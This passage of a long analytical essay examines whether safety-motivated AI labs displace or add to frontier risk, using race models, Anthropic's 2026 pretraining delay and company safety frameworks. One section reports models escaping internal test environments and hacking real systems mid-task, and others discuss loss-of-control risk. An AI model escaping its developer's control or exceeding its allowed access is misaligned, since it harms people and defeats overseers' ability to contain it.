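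People who fear that closing Anthropic would strengthen a less careful company should therefore worry most about where Anthropic's researchers would go. A rival like Meta already has plenty of chips, so a few hundred experienced people who joined and stayed might help it more than another data centre.

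## The chance of building the first dangerous system

People who ask which company would get a lab's researchers and chips if the lab closed are usually worried about what that company would build with them. For them, a lab's slot is its chance of being the first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. Defenders of safety-motivated labs want somebody careful to have that chance.

### A total that can't change

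Suppose that somebody does build such a system. For each lab i, let pᵢ be the probability that lab i builds it first, and rᵢ the probability that a catastrophe follows if it does. The overall probability of a catastrophe from the first dangerous system is then

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Only one lab can be first, so the p's always add up to 1. If one lab's chance rises by 10 percentage points, the other labs' chances must fall by a total of 10 points, so d is 1 whatever the labs do. This is a matter of arithmetic, as with market shares and ranks, and isn't evidence about the AI industry. A lab can still change the r's, including its rivals', and when the system is built. The formula also assumes that somebody builds the system, so it leaves out any effect the lab has on whether that happens.

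Suppose, as an invented example, that three labs could build the first dangerous system. Lab A is careful, with a 30 percent chance of being first and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. For B the figures are 40 and 20 percent, and for C they are 30 and 40 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe, R, is 3 + 8 + 12 = 23 percent. If A had never existed, its 30 percent chance of being first would have gone to B and C.

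| What happens to A's chance of being first | R |
|---|---|
| A keeps it | 23% |
| B gets all of it | 26% |
| B and C share it in proportion to their own chances | 29% |
| C gets all of it | 32% |

A makes the world safer in every row, but only because the table keeps B at 20 percent and C at 40 whether or not A exists. If the race would be calmer without A, and B and C would each be a fifth less dangerous, the 29 percent falls to 23 and A's existence makes no difference. The benefit also disappears if each extra year of safety research makes every lab's system a tenth less dangerous and A's presence brings the first dangerous system forward by two years.

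A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym used numbers to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. The argument supposes that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60 percent when anyone else in the race does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of catastrophe is 33 percent with Anthropic in the race and 40 percent without it. But the commenter assumes that the others would move just as quickly if Anthropic stopped. If its absence raised their chance of success from 60 to 67 percent, stopping would leave the overall risk unchanged, and hardly anyone could claim to estimate these chances to within 7 points.

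The same commenter recalled that Dario Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25 percent. Someone else expected Amodei to think it very low, possibly under 1 percent, if Anthropic gets there first. Both could be right, because the first figure is R and the second is r for Anthropic alone. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first and R is 20 percent, an r of 1 percent for Anthropic implies an average r of almost 30 percent for the other labs.

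### Someone other than Google

OpenAI began with an argument about who should build AI first. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would get startup-like pay if the project succeeded, and it would support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

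Altman wanted to lower Google's p, which helps only if whoever comes first instead has a lower r. The nonprofit structure and the support for regulation were presumably meant to ensure that, though the structure has more to do with who would own the technology than whether it would be safe. The email doesn't mention how Google might respond to a new competitor. If Google became less careful, part of the benefit would be lost, even if OpenAI came first.

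By September 2017, OpenAI's own leaders were unsure whether the right people were leading it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that month, saying they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could use artificial general intelligence to create a dictatorship. But they warned that the structure then under negotiation could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" of the technology, and they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. They were worried about one person taking power, which careful testing does little to prevent. A lab can have a low r for accidents and a high r for dictatorship, so two people using the same formula may be counting different disasters.

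Musk later founded xAI, and other leaders of OpenAI left to found Anthropic. Only one lab can be first, so each new lab took its chance from all the existing ones, including any founded to be safer than Google. If nobody else's r changes and the newcomer takes from the others in proportion, it lowers R only if its own r is below the others' average. A second careful lab therefore needs a lower r than the first did, because the first has already lowered the average.

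Amodei uses the argument selectively. One reason he gives against pausing is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he cares about the p of authoritarian governments. For other American companies, he relies mainly on lowering their r, since his "Race to the Top" is not a race to build safe AI first.

### Racing to the precipice

In the formula, each r is just a number that somebody has to guess. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model in which the competition itself determines how dangerous the winner is. A race goes like this:

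1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s.
4. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
5. The winner's AI works with probability s. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster.

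A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, any team can jump ahead by dropping its precautions, but when μ is large, a weak team stays behind however reckless it is.

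The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. This is easiest to follow when every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up and e is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. It would prefer that chance of success, almost 70 percent, to the leader's success, which it values at only 0.5. So the leader has to lower its own safety first. It can stop at s = 0.6, because the runner-up would then have to go down to 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is worth just as much to it (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). In general, if Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up in capability, the winner's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

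An extra team raises the risk here because it tends to shrink the lead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. A newcomer that ends up in third place changes nothing. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of disaster when e = 0.5. Capabilities range from 0 to 1 in the first three columns of results and from 0 to 4 in the last.

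| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows all capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each knows only its own, and skill matters four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 56% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 63% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 4.0% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, or when they know everybody's. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can raise or lower the risk. A strong team then takes precautions because it expects to win even with them, so the danger comes from races that a weak team wins. With more teams, each one is more tempted to cut corners, but the winner is also less likely to be weak. If skill matters a lot, the second effect can be larger, as in the last column when a third team joins.

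Ignorance is always safest in this model. A lab that publishes its test scores, even for the sake of openness, may make the race more dangerous if the scores show its rivals how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

### Swapping a team and adding one

In the model's terms, a lab that fills a slot replaces an ordinary team with a careful one, while a lab that enlarges the race adds a team. The published model covers additions but not this kind of replacement, because all its teams have the same preferences. No team is inherently more careful than the others, and each takes precautions only when it can do so without too much risk of losing the race.

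Suppose we extend the model slightly so that one of the two teams always takes complete precautions, and everybody knows it. e is still 0.5, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and everybody knows both teams' capabilities. When the ordinary team is ahead, it can take complete precautions too and still win. When it is behind by less than 0.5, it reduces its precautions just enough to win. When it is further behind, it prefers to let the careful team succeed. The chance of disaster is about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent for two ordinary teams.

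Yet the careful team wins only one race in eight (p = 0.125), with an r of 0, while the ordinary team has a p of 0.875 and an r of about 0.095. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the ordinary team, which no longer has to cut corners for fear that its opponent will. If its r had stayed at 0.42, R would have been 36 percent. Defenders who stress that a careful lab might be first may therefore be focusing on the less important effect.

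The careful team could instead join the two ordinary teams without replacing either. In two races out of three, it wouldn't be the most capable team, and the ordinary teams would cut corners against each other as before. Even if all the other races ended safely, the chance of disaster would be about 24 percent, three times as high as after the swap. That is still lower than the 42 percent with only the two ordinary teams, so adding a perfectly careful team could reduce the risk. Adding a third ordinary team raises it to 53 percent.

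The benefit of the swap depends on the careful team never cutting corners and on its rival knowing this. Real labs don't fit this description well. Since version 3, for instance, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has made some of its commitments to delay depend on its competitors. If rivals expect a lab to relax its precautions under pressure, they have to treat it as an ordinary team, and the swap achieves very little.

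One can also lower the r's without replacing anybody. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing the race then matters less because the winner keeps less, which reduces enmity. If the firms promise half of the prize and value the donations as highly as their own success, the effective e falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With two ordinary teams whose capabilities are known, the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 23 percent, and each team still has an even chance of winning.

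### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of human players raced each other. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

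The groups differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent for someone who always chose unsafe development. The researchers preregistered the prediction that a higher maximum would make people play more safely, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. They also expected a separate measure of each person's taste for risk to predict unsafe choices, and it didn't.

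The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, done after these predictions failed. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor. In the baseline case of the most detailed statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. The evidence about race position is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

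Each race had two players throughout, so the experiment did not test entry and doesn't show whether a third competitor makes the other two more reckless. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. People might be more careful if their opponents could suffer too, or less careful if they expected an opponent to cause the disaster anyway.

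Even so, the findings about imitation matter for the slot argument because they suggest that one competitor's conduct can change another's r. They give some support to Amodei's hope that good practice spreads. But in this game, a player who always plays safe falls behind one who doesn't, which puts pressure on the safe player to change. If a careful lab got ahead in some other way, its rivals would be under that pressure instead.

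### Six weeks, or two to three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining by at least six weeks, a real case of a competitor slowing down. According to the paragraph StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

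News coverage sometimes confused this delay with others. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens with a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the passage it quotes from Amodei is about different measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, and had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Holding back a finished model reduces sales, but only the pretraining delay postpones the start of a new one.

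A day later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

Six weeks is 42 days, so the world gains about 6 percent of the time that Anthropic gives up. The ratio could be the same if Anthropic had no rivals, so it doesn't show that rivals fill the other 94 percent or that d is 0.94. If Anthropic were the only AI company on Earth, postponing one pretraining run could still delay dangerous capabilities by just a few days, because its researchers would keep working and it could use its chips for other experiments. Lifland specifies that the estimate is for a delay "while not stopping R&D".

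A small ratio can also come from real replacement. If two labs were level and one closed, the other might reach the same point a day later. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a rival took over or the lab never slowed down much.

The ratio also depends on what happens after the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities for a leading lab that stops doing bigger training runs for a while. The lab may catch up with where it would have been, so that the pause sets it back very little in the long run. Or it may resume at its old rate and remain behind by the full length of the pause. The actual result would probably fall somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where.

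Estimates for another of Amodei's proposals rule out reading such ratios as displacement fractions. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran such waits through the AI Futures Project's model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

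| Measure | Its length | Estimated delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run | 42 days | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Developers wait before using each new model for research | 14 days | 37 days, to superintelligence | 2.6 |
| The same, with a longer wait | 60 days | 126 days, to superintelligence | 2.1 |

The waits delay superintelligence by more than their own length, presumably because they apply again with every new model and the lost time adds up. The ratio measures how much a change in one step of development affects the final date, not how much other developers lose because a lab exists. If the ratio were 1 − d, a ratio of 2.1 would mean a d of −1.1, and we would need to explain how a rule that slows research could make rivals replace a negative amount of it.

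When the "slot" is the chance of being first, a delay of 2 to 3 days may not be the most important result. Suppose Anthropic's chance of being first, p, is 40 percent and its r is 20 percent, while its rivals have an r of 30 percent, so that R is 26 percent. If six weeks of extra work lower Anthropic's p to 38 percent and its r to 18 percent, R falls to about 25.4 percent, even if the first dangerous system arrives on the same day. Without the improvement in safety, R would have risen slightly, to 26.2 percent, because less careful rivals would have had a better chance of being first.

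One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. In that case, neither its p nor its r would change much. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. A third believed that safety problems in the autumn had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If so, the two companies' relative chances would hardly have changed.

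Lifland's own proposal follows from a different view of the r's. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. It therefore proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, and China seemed determined to race regardless, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. In the formula, they would use up their lead to lower their r, but only as far as they could without raising China's p.

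### When the second system matters too

In the race model, the losers' precautions don't matter once somebody has won. That makes sense if the first powerful AI ends the competition, for example by letting its owner stop all the others. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the race may be perpetual, with companies competing to stay ahead rather than to reach an endpoint. They add that being first may not be an advantage, since a later company can benefit from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations. If so, companies would have less reason to cut corners for speed.

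Return to labs A, B and C, with chances of catastrophe of 10, 20 and 40 percent. If only the first system matters, R is 23 percent. If instead all three labs eventually build one, and each could independently cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 57 percent

Without A, the risk is 52 percent. The careful lab, A, now adds risk because building its own system doesn't stop B or C from building theirs. There is no slot in this version, so A can justify its existence only by making B and C safer or by using its own system to protect people from theirs.

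Several companies have used a related argument about the marginal risk of individual models, meaning the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. A company that chooses its competitors' models as the baseline may decide that having weaker safeguards would add very little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, GovAI brief, October 2025) found explicit or implicit references to this idea in the safety frameworks of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

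The six differed a good deal. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That definition is close to a slot argument, because a model can't uniquely enable a scenario once a rival has a similar model. Amazon asked whether a model gave people substantially more help than publicly available research or existing tools, which might include other models.

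Companies rewrite these documents often. Between its February and September 2025 versions, Google DeepMind removed a sentence about following other organisations. Anthropic dropped its exception for careless rivals in its February 2026 rewrite. The other five clauses may also have changed since October 2025.

To judge that weaker safeguards would be harmless, a company has to take three steps:

1. It must establish that the competitor's model really has the dangerous capability.
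2. It must establish that the competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. It must show that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, and it would know far less about a competitor's. Competitors may exaggerate what their models can do and may keep some safeguards secret, both of which make weaker safeguards look more reasonable than they are. If a company had an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of the three steps right, it would get them all right only about half the time.

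The last step can fail even when the company knows everything about its rival, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a model without good safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million. If a company with 100 million users sells this model, about 100 people get the advice. If a competitor with 300 million users lowers its safeguards to match, about 300 more people get it, because the harm the first company causes doesn't reduce the harm its competitor can cause.

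The idea of a slot fits deliberate misuse somewhat better. A terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain nothing from another. But Williams and colleagues list conditions for this that often won't hold. The terrorist has to know that the other model can help and be able to switch to it easily. Using both models must also be no more useful than using one, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because different models have different strengths. Someone might use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code for it.

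The case for matching a careless rival is weakest for loss of control. If each model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent with two models and almost 6 percent with six. Each company can truthfully say that it added only one percentage point. Escaped models might also help each other, which would raise the total risk further.

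Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has been in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four, yet the five mines together caused the disease. Some courts hold every owner liable in such cases, although no single owner could have prevented the harm by taking precautions. A lab that says "someone else would have done it" is in much the same position as these owners if that someone else makes the same argument.

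### Models that nobody can buy

A system can be dangerous without having any customers. A lab could finish a model, decide it was too risky to sell, and still run it on its own computers, where it might escape or help design its successor. Such a model has no market share and appears on no public ranking, so neither of those measures of a slot includes it, but it counts fully toward the lab's chance of being first.

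This is already a practical problem. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company could do that using only models it never releases.

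A pause in releases can shrink one kind of slot while enlarging another. While Anthropic holds back a new model, customers may take their money to a competitor, which shrinks Anthropic's revenue slot. But its chance of building the first dangerous system need not fall, and might even rise if the chips that would have served customers go to research. Lost sales alone therefore don't show that Anthropic is dropping out of the race.

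A company could also stop work on the first dangerous system while still selling its existing models and keeping its revenue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary ban on improving frontier models, explicitly including internal ones, which would have this effect at every company that obeyed. One way to enforce the ban would be to make companies use all their computing power to run models, with a minimum share for outside users. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much milder measure of this type, since it restricts what the company may do with a new model internally, but not when it may sell it.

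Secrecy makes comparisons with competitors harder still. A company can test a rival's public model but can only guess at what the rival has in-house, so it can't credibly argue that its own internal model adds little to the risk. In the race model, hidden capabilities move the teams from the case where each knows every team's strength toward the case where each knows only its own. With two teams and the settings used before, this shift raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 56 percent. If skill matters four times as much, the same shift lowers the chance from 12 to about 5 percent.

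Keeping a model internal lowers part of r, because the public can't misuse a system it can't reach, unless somebody steals the weights. But the danger that Brockman and Sutskever described in 2017 may grow, because a few people at one company would then control a system more powerful than anything available to anyone else.

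## How arguments change the meaning of the slot midway

To equivocate is to use one word in two senses within an argument, so that the premises don't support the conclusion. A driver might say, "If I don't take this space, somebody else will, so my car takes up no extra space in town." The first "space" is a parking spot, which will be filled whatever the driver does, but the second is room on the roads. The person who would have had the spot is now driving around looking for another, so the town has one more car in it.

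The mistake is easy to miss because both halves of the argument sound right and the two senses are related. The conclusion can even be true, if the other person gives up and goes home. People who argue about AI labs make the same kind of mistake, usually without repeating the word "slot". They write "its place", "the frontier" or "the race", and mean something different by it a sentence later.

### The case for the lab

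Hardly anybody sets out the whole defence of a safety-motivated lab as premises and a conclusion. Pieced together from the versions its supporters give, it goes like this:

1. Without the lab, another developer would hold its place.
2. That developer would be less careful.
3. So the lab adds little to total frontier development.
4. So the lab lowers the chance that somebody builds the first dangerous system carelessly.

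Each step is plausible in some sense of "place", but no column of this table makes all four plausible without further evidence.

| Step | Market revenue | Leading place | Input pool | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Another developer would hold it | Partly true | True by definition, as rank | Partly true | True by arithmetic |
| 2. That developer would be less careful | Customers would scatter | Depends on the next lab in line | Staff and chips would scatter | Depends on the average of all the others |
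| 3. The lab adds little in total | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | True if d is near 1 | Doesn't follow |
| 4. A careless first system is less likely | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Needs a link from inputs to who comes first | True if rivals are no more reckless because of the lab |

Step 1 is easiest to defend as a claim about rank. When the third-best lab closes, the fourth-best becomes third without doing anything, so some lab always holds third place. This is true however much research the labs do, so the claim implies nothing about the amount of research.

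The phrase "that developer" in step 2 implies a single successor. If the slot is a rank, there is one, the next lab down. But the lab's customers, researchers and chips would go to several companies, some of them perhaps nearly as careful, and its chance of being first would be divided among everyone still in the race. A defender who means the next lab down at step 1 and the most reckless lab at step 2 is talking about two different developers.

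Step 2 also fits awkwardly with the idea of a slot. One critic of the AI companies argues that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier, because investors and suppliers of computing power have to justify enormous spending. Even a lab with other motives must then pursue profit or fall behind. The more the slot shapes whoever fills it in this way, the more a successor would behave as the lab does now, and the less it matters who that successor is. The critic calls the result a foregone conclusion, which seems too strong, since Anthropic has just postponed a training run under those same pressures. But a defender still needs some reason to think that the lab would stay careful under conditions that would make any other lab less careful.

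The change of meaning causes the most serious error in step 3, which needs displaced inputs. Suppose a lab does 1,000 units of frontier work, each carrying half the risk of a rival's unit, and everyone agrees that another developer would otherwise hold the lab's rank. Someone who assumes that the work would be fully replaced too will set d at 1 and conclude that the lab removes as much risk as 500 units of a rival's work would create. If d for the work is really 0.3, the lab adds as much risk as 200 such units, even though the premise about rank is still true.

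Anthropic's recent success makes step 3 harder to believe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the company is "currently winning that AI race", and it would be odd if the winner added little. But Karpf's evidence is commercial: a planned share sale, a claimed market of $30 trillion and two profitable quarters in a row. A lab can win a commercial race by taking customers from its rivals, which is what supporters hope for. A lead in capability is a bigger problem for them, because the best model in the world would be less advanced without the leader.

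Supporters can reply that it would be only slightly less advanced. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the usual gap between American frontier companies at a few months at most. If the others kept up their speed, removing the leader would delay each new capability by no more than that gap. But they may be close behind because they are chasing the leader and copying what works, in which case the gap understates what the leader adds. A narrow gap is therefore consistent with either a high or a low d.

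For step 4, the slot has to be a chance of being first. During a 2025 argument about Anthropic, one participant imagined an employee who puts the probability of doom at 15 percent if Anthropic builds human-level AI first and at 30 percent if another company does. Someone objected that a calculation of the benefit of having Anthropic must include the probability that Anthropic comes first, and the participant agreed. If that probability is one in three, the benefit is 5 percentage points rather than the full 15, and even this assumes that the other companies would be just as dangerous without Anthropic in the race.

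The meaning of the slot can change within a sentence. In his September essay, Amodei gives two results of not building the technology: humanity loses the benefits, or authoritarian powers get the technology instead. The first assumes that nobody else builds it, so d is 0, while the second assumes that somebody else does, so d may be close to 1. Amodei could fairly answer that he doesn't need to choose between these outcomes because both are bad. But if a single American company abstained, other American companies would probably build the technology, perhaps somewhat later, and his sentence leaves this outcome out.

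A supporter who wants to use one meaning of "slot" throughout the argument has the best chance with the input pool, because a claim about inputs at step 1 supports a claim about total development at step 3. But this weakens step 1 from "another developer would hold its place" to "rivals would have perhaps half of its researchers, chips and money". The conclusion then depends on how careful the lab is compared with those rivals.

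### The case against the lab

The critics' argument is shorter:

1. The lab raised money, hired people and released models that would not otherwise have existed.
2. So there is one more racer.
3. So catastrophe is likelier, or will come sooner.

| Step | What makes it plausible | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New money, staff and models | Counting everything the lab has and does | Counting only what the world has because of the lab |
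| 2. One more racer | Counting labs within some distance of the leader | Evidence that no other lab would have been there |
| 3. Catastrophe is likelier or sooner | Assuming more total work, or more dangerous rivals | Evidence of one or the other |

The first step confuses the claim that there would be no Claude without Anthropic with the claim that there would be no model as good as Claude by the same date. The first claim is certainly true. The second may not be, but only it would show that the lab moved the frontier. The mistake is even easier to see with people, because Anthropic's researchers would exist without the lab and would be doing something.

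A new competitor doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of work on AI. If a company with 1,000 researchers splits into two companies with 500 each, there is one more competitor but the same number of people doing the work. Anthropic began with a split of roughly this kind. A critic can still argue that two rival companies cut more corners than one, but that is a claim about how dangerous each system is. To claim that catastrophe will also come sooner, the critic needs separate evidence that the split increased the total work or made the same people work faster.

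Showing that AI will arrive sooner also doesn't show that the outcome will be worse. Critics usually assume that earlier AI is more dangerous, but some of the people they criticise denied this. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that "hardware overhang" was a common argument there in the early days. According to this argument, if AI research goes slowly while computer chips keep improving, developers will one day have far more hardware than they have been using, and progress will come in a sudden jump. In hindsight Christiano thought the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. One reply is that developers who buy more chips give manufacturers a reason to produce more, so racing ahead replenishes the overhang as well as using it up.

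Amodei has a different reason for thinking that early haste did little harm. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then, whereas a year or two gained now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a critic needs to specify which months were lost. Shifting all AI development a year earlier would also shift the period when extra time is most useful, but wouldn't necessarily shorten it. It would leave less time for governments, and for any safety research that doesn't depend on having strong models.

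### "Moderate accelerationists"

The fullest version of the case against Anthropic is a long 2025 forum post. It argues that Anthropic's founders and their close colleagues acted in effect as "moderate accelerationists" (an accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible), because they sped up AI considerably and gave faulty safety reasons for doing so.

The author, who openly describes the post as one-sided, criticises five courses of action. Three are lobbying for weak regulation, working with the military, and campaigning about speculative risks that are cheap to address. The other two, which concern speed, are scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then founding a company that competed on capabilities. The author claims that each of these two shortened the time to advanced AI so much that nothing else the group did could make up for it.

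That is a claim about net effects, and the author has relevant evidence for the GPT years, much of it from journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer when people considered a few dozen chips a lot for one model. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. Microsoft had made its first investment, of $1 billion, only after a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 won over Bill Gates, the last doubter among its leaders.

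Other companies weren't close to doing the same thing. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its leaders didn't act on Jeff Dean's plea to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders weren't interested either. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal before ChatGPT showed that there was money in it. This is good evidence against the claim that somebody else would have built GPT-3 at about the same time.

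But the evidence about GPT-3 concerns a different decision from the founding of Anthropic. GPT-3 came out in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so it would have come out even if nobody had founded Anthropic. The evidence supports the view that Amodei's group should not have scaled up GPT, and it may affect how far one trusts their judgement now, but it can't show that founding Anthropic added a competitor to the AI race.

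For Anthropic, the author mostly lists what the company did. It told investors in 2023 that it would need a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July, it was the first to offer a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times the limit for ChatGPT. In October 2024, it was the first to release an agent that could operate a web browser, although the agent worked poorly. The author doesn't subtract what other labs would have done anyway. The list therefore shows that Anthropic competed hard, which is a fair complaint about a company that had seemed to promise restraint, but it doesn't show that AI advanced further as a result. The author also concedes that none of the releases was a major advance on the state of the art, and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI.

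Evidence about rivals' plans would repair the argument. If OpenAI had been due to offer a similar reading limit in September 2023 and did so on schedule, Anthropic's release made one feature available two months earlier. If OpenAI had no such plan and rushed to make one, the release also changed what OpenAI did. The billion dollars needs similar evidence, because it adds to the total only if it came from investors who wouldn't have given it to another lab.

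### Two weeks in November 2022

There is evidence of this kind for one very important product, ChatGPT. According to Inside Retail, OpenAI's managers had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told the staff to get one ready as fast as possible. One person familiar with the matter recalled that they suddenly had two weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gives a similar timetable and reports that the order to put out a free chatbot in two weeks confused some staff, who had been working all year toward releasing GPT-4 in early 2023.

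If the March plan would otherwise have held, Anthropic caused ChatGPT to be released three to four months earlier, which is the kind of net effect the critics' argument requires. It probably also led Google's leaders and Chinese investors to change course earlier, since they did so only after seeing ChatGPT.

Anthropic caused this without releasing anything. It later said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. A critic who counted only Anthropic's releases in 2022 would miss what may be its largest effect of that year. The displacement fraction can't measure this effect because it divides by the lab's own amount, which was zero.

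The episode is awkward for supporters, because holding a model back is what a careful lab is supposed to do. It is also a smaller matter than the critics' general charge, since three to four months is much less than the "few years" by which the post's author guesses that OpenAI's existence shortened the wait for a product like ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was nearly ready, so the earlier launch brought forward public attention, and the investment that followed it, more than any new ability.

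Even without Anthropic, OpenAI might not have kept to the March date. A rumour about another company's chatbot might have alarmed Altman just as much. But if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have argued for waiting. In Hao's account, Amodei had wanted to scale up GPT quickly and keep the result private for a time.

### Whose work would have happened anyway

The "moderate accelerationists" post also applies the slot argument to safety. Amodei's group helped develop a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. The post blames this method for making GPT fit to sell. But it gives the group little credit for making the models better behaved, arguing that any company that got there first would have done much the same because customers and regulators would have insisted. The post thus treats the group as replaceable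 when assigning credit for safety, but not when assigning blame for capabilities.

Supporters tend to do the reverse, assuming that somebody else would have built the models but nobody else would have done the safety research. A hypothetical lab that does 200 units of safety work and 1,000 units of capabilities work illustrates the effect of these assumptions.

| | d for safety work | d for capabilities work | Safety work added | Capabilities work added |
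|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0 | 0.9 | 200 | 100 |
| Critic | 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

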